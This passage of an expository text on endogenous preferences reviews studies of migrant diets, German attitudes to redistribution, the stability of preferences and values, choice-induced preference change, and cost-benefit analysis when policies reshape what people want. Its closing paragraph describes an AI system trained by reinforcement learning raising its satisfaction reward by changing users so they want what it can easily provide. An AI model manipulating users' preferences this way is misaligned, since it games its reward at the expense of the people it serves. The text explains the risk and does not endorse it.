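In *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, a later study of Indian migrants, Atkin (2016) tried to separate these explanations. The paper opens with the Bengal famine of 1943, when officials found wheat spoiling in grain stores because people were reluctant to eat it in place of rice. Hungry people might refuse wheat because they dislike it, don't know its nutritional value, or don't know how to cook it.

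Atkin used surveys of 240,040 households from 1983 and 1987–88. In about 6 per cent of them, the husband or wife had moved from another state. The migrants got 1.6 per cent fewer calories than similar neighbours who spent the same amount on food. The average conceals large differences:

| Migrant households | Calories compared with similar neighbours |
|---|---|
| Home diet gives fewer calories per rupee than the local diet | 3.2% fewer |
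| The same, and both husband and wife are migrants | 7.2% fewer |
| Home diet is among the quarter best suited to local prices | 2.1% more |

If the migrants just didn't know about local foods, the calorie gap should close as they learn. It did shrink, but migrants with unsuitable home diets still got 1.7 per cent fewer calories after at least twenty years in their new village. Literate households, which can presumably learn about local foods more easily, did no better. Migrants also moved further towards local foods where their home diet was most costly, so they seem to have known the cost.

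To test the recipe explanation, Atkin compared migrant husbands with migrant wives. Women do most of the food shopping and cooking in Indian households, so if migrants simply lacked local recipes, the gap should be larger when the wife is the newcomer. In villages where the home diet provided few calories for the money, the gap was 1.9 per cent when only the wife had migrated and 3.3 per cent when only the husband had. Atkin attributes this to husbands having more say over what the family eats. The difference between husbands and wives was largest in northern India, where women tend to have less power at home, and disappeared in the south.

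Atkin makes a strong case that neither ignorance nor a lack of recipes fully explains what migrants eat. But the comparison deals only with the cook's skill. Stigler and Becker could reply that a migrant husband builds up capital by eating, as their music lover did by listening. Thirty years of eating rice would have made each bowl more rewarding to him, while his taste for good meals remained the same as his neighbour's. The slow shrinking of the gap fits this account and slowly changing wants equally well.

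### East and West Germany

Political institutions may also affect preferences. Between 1945 and 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that redistributed income extensively. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in what each group stood to gain. The effect was strongest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

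That now looks optimistic, because *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) found that the difference remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more and more slowly. Even among people born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to think the state should provide financial security for families and the elderly.

By then East and West Germans had lived under the same national government for decades, so differences in what they knew about it are unlikely to explain the gap. But they had learned different things before 1990. An East German who remembers guaranteed employment may want security no more than a West German does, but expect more from the state. That would be a derived preference change. Parents can pass on such beliefs as well as wants, so the evidence from younger people doesn't settle which of the two differs.

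Communism may not have caused the whole difference, either. Millions of people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control had the most reason to go. Their departure would have made the remaining population more favourable to the state without changing anyone's mind, with the largest effect on the older generations. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In 1997, East Germans favoured state support more than West Germans did in all five areas studied: unemployment, sickness, family, old age and nursing care. Turkish migrants in West Germany also favoured it more than West Germans did in four of the five, though Turkey had never been communist.

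### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Suppose researchers find 300 similar towns where nobody has tasted a certain drink, and divide them at random into three groups. In every town they publish the same facts about the drink and hold several free tastings. In the second group they also run a year of advertising that contains no facts. In the third they also give everyone a free supply for a year.

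At the end of the year, the researchers ask people to predict how much they will enjoy a glass, and then serve them one. If predictions are equally accurate in all three groups, people probably know about equally well what they are buying. The researchers then sell the drink in every town at the same price, ready to drink, so that skill in preparing it makes no difference. They also record sales of other drinks, to see whether people want more to drink or have only switched from one drink to another.

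Higher sales in the second or third group would show that exposure had done more than inform people. To find out whether exposure had built consumption capital or created a want, the researchers would have to take the drink away and ask people how satisfied they were without it.

| What exposure does | Sales compared with the first group | Satisfaction after the drink is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
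| Only informs people | The same | The same |
| Builds consumption capital, as with music | Higher | The same |
| Creates a new want | Higher | Lower |

The second row follows from Stigler and Becker's model of music if we assume that someone who hears no music gets no appreciation from it. A music lover with no music is then no worse off than a person who never learned to listen. If exposure had instead created a new want, the music lover would be worse off, because that want would go unsatisfied.

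Becker and Murphy could still explain the third row with constant tastes by saying that a year of consuming the drink had built up a harmful stock, as smoking does. Galbraith would have little reason to object. Whether economists call the cause a want or a stock, the producers would have left people worse off without the drink than if they had never heard of it.

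## How stable tastes and values are when the same people are asked again

To find out whether a year of free drinks had changed what people want, researchers would have to question the same people at least twice. But people often give different answers the second time even if nothing has happened to them in between, so the researchers would need to know how much of the difference came from changed preferences and how much from careless or uncertain answers.

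### Three meanings of "stable"

Suppose three colleagues rate their willingness to take risks at 3, 5 and 7, and a year later at 4, 6 and 8. Their ranking is the same, but every answer, and so the average, has risen by a point. If they had answered 7, 5 and 3 the second time, the average would be the same, but the most cautious and the boldest would have swapped places.

Real surveys show the same mixture. Hardardottir (2017), in *Long term stability of time preferences*, used a long-running Dutch survey and found that the ranking of people by patience was stable, but average patience was higher when the economy was growing faster. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, followed about 1,400 people who chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. After two years, the average was unchanged and most people's positions were similar, but some individuals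 showed signs of instability.

A change in a person's patience can upset her plans even if she meets Strotz's condition for consistent planning. The woman who took off a fifth of a reward's value for each week of waiting planned to wait for a bonus of 80 instead of taking 60 a week earlier. If she has become less patient by the time she can take the 60, and now takes off 30 per cent a week, the 80 is worth only 56 to her and she takes the 60. *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (2025) suggests that this happens in practice. The evidence from Danish adults was compatible with their taking off a constant proportion for each week of waiting at any one time, but not with that proportion staying the same over time.

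### What measurement error does

Researchers usually summarise repeated answers with a correlation. It is 1 if people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 if their first answers give no clue to their second. In a simple model,

observed correlation = reliability × correlation between the underlying preferences

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. The rest comes from slips, moods and misread questions.

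If reliability is 0.6 and nobody's preferences ever change, the observed correlation will be 0.6 after both a week and ten years. If it is 0.6 after a week but 0.45 after ten years, the underlying preferences correlate at 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 over the ten years. Noise can therefore explain a low correlation that stays level, but a correlation that falls as the gap lengthens suggests that preferences have changed.

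*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of attitudes to risk from 579,114 people to separate noise from real change. Reliability was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks. It averaged 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, such as drinking or gambling, but ranged from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. It was only 0.25 for choices between lotteries and similar tasks, which economists tend to favour. Correlations between repeated self-reports fell substantially over the years, so some people really had changed. Correlations for the tasks started low and fell less.

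The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Low reliability explained very little of this disagreement. Bagaïni and colleagues conclude that the measures may not capture a single underlying preference, in which case the question of whether "risk preference" is stable has no single answer. High stability in a measure can also mislead, because how often people smoke, for example, depends on addiction as well as on their appetite for risk.

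Whether preferences appear stable can depend on how much of the data is used. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices between bets with the values they put on them, the two methods that produced Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals. The answers were largely consistent with stable preferences plus noise when only some of the data was used, but substantially inconsistent with that explanation when richer data was used under the same assumptions.

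Patience seems easier to measure than willingness to take risks. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 publications on how people discount delayed or uncertain rewards. The average correlation between first and second measurements was 0.67, and it was highest when the gap was under a month. The average level of discounting barely changed. *Intra-individual stability of two survey measures on forward-looking attitude* (Preuss, 2021) also found long-term stability in Dutch and German surveys, and the many life events it examined didn't explain which people changed.

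### Basic values over the years

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted people's general values into ten types and arranged them in a circle. Values close together on the circle are compatible, and those on opposite sides conflict. For example, stimulation (the wish for novelty and excitement) lies opposite security and conformity, and power lies opposite concern for other people.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured nine of the ten values seven times between 2008 and 2020 in 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start. The correlation between two measurements of the same value averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. It was also about 0.53 between 2017 and 2020. If no one's values changed in the first year, the correlation of 0.53 reflects only the reliability of the measure, and the underlying values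 correlated at about 0.44/0.53 = 0.83 over the twelve years. Any real change during that first year would make the true twelve-year figure lower.

Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's own order of values in 2008 and 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61, and for half of the people it was above 0.70. One person's order was almost exactly reversed, which may be due more to misreading the scale than to a real change in values.

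Younger people's values changed most. Over twelve years, the average correlation for a value was 0.34 among Millennials and 0.47 among baby boomers. As Millennials got older, they cared less about stimulation and power and more about security. But they still liked pleasure more than older generations did, so some differences between young and old reflect when people were born rather than how old they are.

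Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues found higher correlations in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, which followed 270 people initially aged 20 to 28. The average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Young adults' values are unlikely to be more stable over four years than those of adults of all ages over one year, so the difference from the Dutch figures probably comes largely from the samples and questionnaires. For adolescents, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years.

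Some of the change is more than noise. In the four longitudinal studies in *The Structure of Value Change*, conflicting values tended to move in opposite directions and compatible ones in the same direction. For example, a person who came to care more about security would tend to care less about novelty. Independent errors in answering each question would not produce that pattern.

Major events may cause some of these changes. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists studies that found shifts in values after serious illness, war, migration, terrorist attacks and military service in Afghanistan. But people also choose some of their experiences to suit their values. In a study of English police trainees described in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, those who already considered certain values important were more likely to develop them further during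 training. The job may have strengthened values that had helped draw them to it.

Living with a partner may also affect people's tastes. *It's complicated* (2026) tested the hypothesis that singles and couples have the same preferences over what they consume. Dutch data contradicted it, but Russian and Spanish data did so only for some combinations of years. Prices hardly varied in some of the other years, which makes a change of taste hard to detect from purchases.

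### Choosing who gets a kidney

People's moral judgements can vary within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, life expectancy gained, number of children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not recognise the repeats.

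The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of the five planned sessions and passed the attention checks. Sessions were about two days apart, and all five took a little over eight days. For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues counted how often each person departed from their own most common answer. The rate ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent across pairs, and was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. For comparison, someone who tossed a coin each time would have a rate of about 38 per cent over ten showings.

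People were less consistent when they found the choice between two patients difficult, considered more features, or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes in people's answers were not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because noise would produce it too. A passing mood won't change someone's answer if her fixed principles strongly favour one patient, but it easily could if the two patients are nearly equal by those principles.

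They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time gap. This is better evidence of change, because constant noise would reduce agreement equally at every gap.

Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether they had worked out what they thought mattered most, as March and Dewey would expect, or had become tired and stopped reading everything. A hospital that wanted to follow their judgement should use their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second.

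Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the answers. They compared the 153 people whose answers and estimated weights were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were relatively stable. A neural network trained separately on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, had an error rate 5 points higher in that group, though it made more errors than the neural network in every group.

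Much of this gap would exist even if no one's principles had changed. If a person departs from her usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one time in five. But in the unstable group, the model also made more errors when more questions separated the answers it was trained on from the answers it had to predict. This happened with training data from three of the four sessions tested. Either people's principles were shifting or they were answering more carelessly.

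*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which people gave different scores to the same chatbot answer. It classed only one case, or 2 per cent, as genuine preference instability. The other categories included answers from people who had no real opinion and preferences that people made up on the spot.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

Asking people to choose might change their preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several products, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. On average, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can reduce this discomfort by deciding that the toaster wasn't so good.

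Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's design can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change, because a choice reveals something about a person's preferences that her first ratings missed.

Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster and a lamp 7 out of 10. Each rating is one point too high or too low, so how much a person really likes each item is either a 6 or an 8, which we assume are equally likely. People choose the item they really like more, or choose at random if they like both equally. When they rate the items again, their ratings are just as noisy, but the errors cancel out on average.

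| Number of people | Average second rating of the chosen item | Average second rating of the rejected item |
|---|---|---|
| 25 who really like both at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 25 who really like both at 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 who really like one at 8 and the other at 6 | 8 | 6 |
| All 100 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The toaster and the lamp both started with a rating of 7, and their ratings now differ by one point, although everyone likes each item exactly as much as before.

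The same problem affected an experiment with four-year-olds and stickers. Each child had three stickers they seemed to like equally. Children who picked sticker A over sticker B then chose between B and C, and only 37 per cent took B. The experimenters had expected 50 per cent if rejecting B had no effect. But if a child who picks A prefers it to B, only three orders of preference are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. The child prefers C to B in two of them. If the three orders are equally likely, only a third of the children should take B even if their preferences are fixed.

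Chen and Risen tested their objection by having some people choose only after ranking the items twice. In the example, these people would show the same one-point gap, and their choice could not have caused it. In the first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had ranked seventh and ninth. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 places among those who chose after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference that was close to significant (p = 0.06).

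Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that fixed preferences must produce an apparent shift towards the chosen item. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* disproves this with a counterexample in which the apparent shift goes the other way. Brehm's design is still flawed, because fixed preferences can produce an apparent shift where there should be none.

Some later experiments avoided the problem by making the choice uninformative about what people already liked. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes one in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but had really seen strings of nonsense letters. Afterwards, they gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Ratings did not rise when a computer had made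 the choice. Johansson et al. (2013) led people to believe they had chosen faces they had actually rejected. People later found those faces more attractive and chose them more often. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this, because a real rejection is evidence that the person liked the face less.

These experiments support a real effect, but a smaller one than psychologists had thought. Researchers usually report its size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. An earlier review of uncorrected studies had found a d of 0.61, whereas Izuma and Murayama got 0.26 from four corrected studies. *Choice changes preferences not merely reflects them*, a later analysis of 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants, puts it at 0.40 (margin of error 0.32 to 0.49). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means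 that someone who has made a choice will show a larger shift than someone in a comparison group about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance alone.

The direction of the effect fits von Weizsäcker's assumption that preferences shift in favour of what people have. But most of the evidence concerns ratings made soon after a choice, and he needs lasting shifts. One team reported an effect after three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt it, partly because the team didn't report a significant difference from the control condition at that point. Kanwal and Tran write that choices change preferences most often when the preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A person unsure whether she likes a print may also infer from her choice that she does, which would change her belief about herself rather than what she wants.

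### A week, a year and a decade

Because correlations are hard to translate into practical advice, the table shows what percentage of the people in the upper half of a group at the first measurement would still be there at the second, if scores follow a bell curve. With no stability, the figure would be 50 per cent. The figures for patience come from a study by Kirby and colleagues, cited in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*.

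| Measure | Gap | Correlation | Still in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 5 weeks | 0.77 | 78% |
| Patience | 1 year | 0.71 | 75% |
| Values, Dutch adults | 1 year | 0.53 | 68% |
| Values, Dutch adults | 12 years | 0.44 | 65% |

Over a week, a planner can usually treat preferences as fixed, but should not rely on a single answer. Asking people several times helps more than allowing for changes in their preferences. If one lottery task has a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine such tasks has a reliability of 0.75, as long as their errors are independent. The kidney judgements are a partial exception, because some people may still have been working out what they thought.

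Fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption for most adults over a year, and a better one for the average of a large group than for any one person. A planner should check preferences again after a war, a serious illness or a move abroad. Even a large group's average can shift with the economy.

It is risky to assume that an individual's values will stay stable over a decade, especially if the person was under 30 at the start. Long-term evidence is also scarce. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier publications that followed values across the whole of adult life, one of them by Leijen and colleagues.

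These figures don't establish that values last longer than particular tastes, though psychologists generally expect them to. The correlations for patience are higher than those for values, and people's reports of how much they smoke are more reliable than the measures of either. Families who move can also keep buying their old brands for years. The measures differ too much in reliability for a fair comparison, which would require following the same people's values and tastes with equally good measures. The Dutch figures do show that values change slowly, since the correlation fell only from 0.53 to 0.44 between the first year and the twelfth.

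Even a lasting value may be of limited help in planning. A woman who cares about security all her life may look for it in a permanent job at 30 and in a paid-off mortgage at 50. Someone who knew only that she valued security could not have told her at 30 whether to take the safer job or buy the house.

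## Public plans that change the preferences they were based on

A council deciding whether to build a tram line has a harder version of that woman's problem, because the line may last a century and most of its passengers have not been born yet. Governments usually assess such projects by cost-benefit analysis. Analysts estimate what people would pay for each effect, such as a shorter journey or a quieter street, add up the amounts and subtract the costs. But what people would pay depends on what they want now, and decades of living with trams may change those wants.

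### How long preferences can count as fixed

In *The evolution of preferences*, Norton, Costanza and Bishop (1998) accept that economists can treat tastes as given in the short term, because tastes usually change slowly. They object to assuming this for policies whose effects last for decades or centuries. Over such periods, education, advertising and changing customs will alter what people want. Economists then can't define the best policy as the one that gives people what they want, because they would first have to decide which wants to count.

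One example from Norton and colleagues is a desert city that is running short of water because residents like green lawns. If the city raises the price of water, people will put up with brown lawns and feel deprived. It could instead open a garden of native plants and run courses on xeriscaping, or gardening with plants that need little water. Norton and colleagues expect people who come to like this kind of garden to save water and feel better off.

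Whether they really are better off depends on the comparison. Suppose a resident values her lawn and a desert garden as follows, in dollars a year after paying for water:

| | Lawn | Desert garden |
|---|---|---|
| By her old tastes | 300 − 100 = 200 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| By her new tastes | 150 − 100 = 50 | 250 − 20 = 230 |

By her old tastes, she is 170 worse off with the garden than with the lawn, and by her new tastes she is 180 better off. Subtracting the 200 she used to get from the lawn from the 230 she now gets from the garden gives a gain of 30, but this compares a value from her old tastes with one from her new tastes, which Dixit and Norman refused to do when they studied advertising.

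In *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) consider a planner designing a new urban district. They cite research finding that people who move from a city with good public transport to one where most people drive tend to own fewer cars, perhaps because they keep their old habits. Some of them, though, may have chosen the first city because they never wanted a car. Mattauch and Hepburn add that researchers can't yet tell whether people learn such habits from the streets or from their neighbours. The planner's decision matters either way, because nobody can learn to live without a car in a district that offers no other way to get around.

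Changing tastes also affect estimates of what it costs to cut carbon emissions, because those costs include the value of whatever people give up. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* uses the example of meat. Suppose a household would need 200 a year to make up for eating less meat, but only 50 a year after ten years of getting used to other food. Over forty years, an economist who assumes fixed tastes would estimate the cost at 8,000, while one who allows for the change would estimate 3,500 (2,000 for the first ten years and 1,500 for the next thirty). *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* similarly concludes that policies which change people's tastes in travel and diet could increase the net benefits of reaching zero emissions. The lower estimate assumes that later meals should be valued by the tastes people will have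 when they eat them, which is reasonable but still a choice of standard.

### Rights that change what people want

Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argued that lawmakers influence preferences as soon as they decide who has a right to what. In one survey he cites, hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a duck habitat, but would want at least $1,044 to accept it. Suppose a developer would gain $600 per hunter by draining the marsh. If he has the right to drain it, the hunters won't offer enough to stop him, and a cost-benefit analysis will recommend draining it. If the hunters have the right to keep it, they will demand more than he would gain, and the analysis will recommend keeping it.

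This contradicts part of a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase. He argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the marsh will end up in the same use no matter who has the right to it. Sunstein replied that Coase assumed people's valuations were fixed, even though having a right often makes people value it more.

A government can't avoid the problem by staying out. If it lets a factory pollute, it gives the factory a right to pollute, because the police will stop the neighbours from shutting it down themselves. Sunstein concluded that a government sometimes can't know what people prefer until it has acted, and that it can't justify a rule by citing preferences the rule produced.

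The evidence that ownership affects valuations is fairly strong. In an experiment Sunstein describes, 56 per cent of people who could choose between a mug and a chocolate bar took the chocolate. Among people who already had a mug, 89 per cent refused to exchange it for chocolate. But some explanations of such results don't involve a change in preferences. For instance, the hunters might feel more responsible for the ducks if they had sold the marsh. Sunstein thought these explanations could not account for all the findings.

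The experiments also measure effects over minutes, while a planner needs to know about effects over decades. Sunstein mostly offers hypotheses about these long-term effects. He suggests that recycling annoys people at first but may become satisfying once it is a habit, so a law that requires it could be less of a burden than people expect. He also proposed studying states that had passed seat-belt laws and then repealed them. If wearing a belt had become a habit, many people would keep wearing one for a while after the repeal.

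Sunstein didn't think his argument ruled out ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A decision about one bus stop will hardly change how a city likes to travel, so analysts can use existing preferences. The difficulty grows with the size of the project. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, therefore focuses on large-scale interventions, such as those environmental economists study.

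### Choosing a standard

Suppose a council can afford either a ring road or a tram line. The table gives each project's net benefit, in millions, under three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used | Ring road | Tram line |
|---|---|---|
| What residents want now | 60 | 40 |
| What residents would want after thirty years with the road | 70 | 30 |
| What residents would want after thirty years with the trams | 35 | 80 |

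The council should build the road if it goes by people's present preferences. The best argument for this standard is that officials can find out what people want now instead of relying on their own opinions about how people ought to travel. Its main weakness is that it leaves out most of the people who will use the project. In *Philosophy protects the climate*, Broome (2025) makes a similar point about economists who would use today's interest rates to decide how much future benefits should count. Those rates can't reflect what future generations want, because future generations have no part in today's financial markets.

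Even present preferences may not give a single answer. Sunstein notes that people support laws to protect endangered species but spend little of their own money to protect them. They may want to contribute only if everyone else has to, or they may vote for ideals that they don't act on when they shop. Sunstein thinks it is a mistake to assume that either the purchase or the vote reveals the true preference.

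If the council judges each project by the preferences it would produce, trams win 80 to 70. This standard has the advantage of using the views of the people who will live with the result. But officials have to forecast those views, and they can make almost any project look good if people will get used to it. Norton and colleagues imagine a generation that develops every wilderness. Its descendants might be content with theme parks and virtual reality, but Norton and colleagues think they would have lost a good deal, even if their own preferences registered no loss. The council could require, as von Weizsäcker would, that people reach their new preferences by steps they welcome, but it can't build a tram line in such steps. It also can't easily average the rows, as Pettigrew does for one person's earlier and later selves, because the result would depend on the weights.

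Mattauch and Hepburn think a more direct measure of how well people's lives are going, such as reported well-being, would be a better, though not entirely satisfactory, guide to long-term climate policy. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the familiar difficulty that institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives, so reported well-being can change when only those aspirations have.

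The council might approve only plans that people would favour both before and after their preferences change. Such a plan is hard to object to, since the council has ignored neither the old preferences nor the new ones. Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi (2017), in *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences*, mention a model in which education makes selfish people more altruistic, so that they waste less effort competing for existing wealth. In some circumstances, this leaves people better off according to both their selfish and their altruistic preferences.

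In the council's case, residents prefer the road now and would still prefer it after using it for thirty years, so the road passes. But their later preference adds no support for the road if people's preferences shift towards whatever they have. If the council also considers the preferences that trams would produce, neither project is better than the other by all three sets of preferences. The council can still conclude that either project is better than building nothing, because every figure in the table is positive.

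### Adding a moral ranking

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a society may reasonably care about what its members come to want, as well as about how far they get it. They combine two scores:

social objective = F(M, W)

W is an ordinary welfare function. M is a moral evaluation function, which scores people's preferences by how close they come to some virtue. F gives weight to both.

They apply this first to Becker and Murphy's model of addiction. Assume that a consumer's habit harms nobody else and that the government gives back whatever it collects in tax. She already plans her consumption to suit herself, so by W alone the best tax is zero. Bhatt and colleagues let M fall as her stock of past consumption grows. Suppose a tax of t lowers W by 0.1 × t² and lowers the stock by t units, and that society values each unit of reduction at 0.5. The tax then brings a net gain of

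0.5t − 0.1t²

which is greatest when t is 2.5. However little society values the reduction, the best tax will be above zero, because the first small amount of tax has hardly any effect on W.

A moral ranking can also justify less intervention. In their other model, children who receive more from their parents early in life grow up less patient. An inheritance tax encourages parents to give more while the child is young and leave less later. In a numerical example, a 20 per cent tax maximises W. Giving weight to patience lowers the best tax, which falls to zero if the weight is large enough.

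This approach can recommend an outcome that everybody likes less, a drawback that Bhatt and colleagues accept. They propose following a unanimous preference unless the preferred outcome is worse in some other ethically important way.

Somebody also has to choose the virtue and its weight. Bhatt and colleagues define perfect patience as caring about one's future self as much as one's present self. To support their choice of virtues, they cite a survey that found explicit praise of temperance in seven of eight religious and philosophical traditions. But people can admire temperance without agreeing that a pleasure ten years from now should count as much as one today.

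The moral score also doesn't determine which preferences belong in W. The trams need a moral bonus of more than 20 to beat the road if W uses residents' present preferences, but they need no bonus if W uses the preferences each project would produce.

### The charge of paternalism

Many economists think that governments should not decide what people ought to want. Robert Solow wrote in 1993 that the preferences of future generations are "none of our business". Norton and colleagues reply that people who preserve a wilderness can't believe this. They give up timber and farmland in the hope that their descendants will value the place, and would be unlikely to do so if they expected the next generation to clear it as soon as that became profitable.

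Norton and colleagues also point out that advertisers influence people's preferences every day, and would rather have citizens openly debate which preferences to encourage. Mattauch and Hepburn add that any decision about infrastructure will shape preferences, including a decision not to regulate it. A council that rejects the trams to avoid interfering with people's tastes will leave the next generation to grow up with cars.

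These are good replies to anyone who wants a government with no influence on preferences. But a critic of paternalism can accept that some influence is unavoidable and still object when a government sets out to change preferences. A council that builds trams to carry passengers, knowing that some of them will lose interest in driving, is doing something different from one that builds trams to make people dislike cars.

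Norton and colleagues doubt that governments can always keep to this distinction. Health officials may give teenagers only facts about smoking, but they choose those facts for their effect and would consider the campaign a failure if teenagers kept developing a taste for it. This argument is more convincing for smoking than for lawns or trams, because most smokers would rather not get cancer. Norton and colleagues admit that many campaigns to change public values may serve narrow interests, and that there is no foolproof way to tell which ones do.

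Their democratic answer also has a limit, because earlier plans helped form the preferences that voters bring to the debate. Sunstein thinks Americans have adapted so thoroughly to cars that they resist public transport more than Europeans do. If so, a free and well-informed debate in an American suburb might favour roads largely because the suburb already has them.

Fabian and Dold (2025) take up the same problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any. They offer a conditional defence of nudges based on preferences that are stable, reasonable, autonomous and associated with well-being, and they describe how people develop such preferences through learning. For a tram line, however, many of the people who would have to learn this way are not yet alive.

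### Keeping options open

The council could delay the decision by buying a strip of land on which it can later build either project. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explained why people might pay for such a delay. Many people prefer a menu with both salad and steak to one with either alone, although someone who only wanted the best item on the menu would see no value in the other. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, people who choose menus this way behave as if they are uncertain about their future tastes.

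With two possible tastes, the value of a set of options A is

V(A) = p₁ × (value of the best option in A under taste 1) + p₂ × (value of the best option in A under taste 2)

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of each taste. Suppose residents are equally likely to end up wanting trams or wanting a road, and each taste values its own project at 10 and the other at 0. If the council commits to trams now, the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and committing to the road also gives 5. If it keeps the land free and waits, it can build whichever project people turn out to want, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The council should therefore be willing to pay up to 5 to keep both options.

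The council can't easily find out the chances by asking residents what they would pay to keep the land free. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind can't separate people's beliefs about their future tastes from the strength of those tastes. A half chance of valuing trams at 10 contributes 5 to the total, and so does a quarter chance of valuing them at 20. Sadowski solves this by observing how people's choices between menus vary with outside circumstances, which for the council might include the price of fuel.

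People may also misjudge how useful an option will be. Ahn and Sarver (2013) compare the options people keep open with the ones they later choose, and allow for people who completely fail to foresee a taste they later have. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer fewer options, as the gambler did when she asked the casino to turn her away.

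A more basic difficulty is the independence assumption in Kreps's formula, which Sadowski also writes out. The chances of people having particular preferences are the same whichever options the council keeps. If people tend to want whatever they grow up with, building trams will raise the chance that they want trams, and the calculation will give quite different results.

| Chance that residents come to want whatever the council builds | Value of committing now | Value of keeping both options, before costs | Most the council should pay to keep both |
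|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose keeping the land free costs 2, so that waiting is worth 8. If the chance is 0.5, committing is worth 5, so the council should wait. If the chance is 0.9, committing is worth 9, so the council should commit. The table is also accurate only if waiting doesn't affect people's tastes, but after ten years beside an empty strip of land, residents may want a park.

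All these figures measure the outcome by what people will want later, so they share that standard's weakness. If later generations were certain to lose interest in wilderness once it was gone, keeping it would have no value in the calculation. Norton and colleagues would reject that result, but they would need grounds other than flexibility.

Keeping options open is more useful to a council that doesn't know how far people's tastes will follow its decision. If it thinks chances of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally plausible, committing is worth 7 on average. Waiting is worth 8 after subtracting the cost of the land, and some residents may have changed their minds by the time the council decides.

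## AI systems that change the preferences they are meant to serve

A video site or an AI assistant can try thousands of small actions on each user and find out within seconds which ones pleased them, whereas a council that builds a tram line waits decades to see what residents come to want. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to do whatever brings the most reward over time. If the reward measures a user's satisfaction, the system can increase it by giving her more of what she wants or by changing her so that she wants what it can easily provide.

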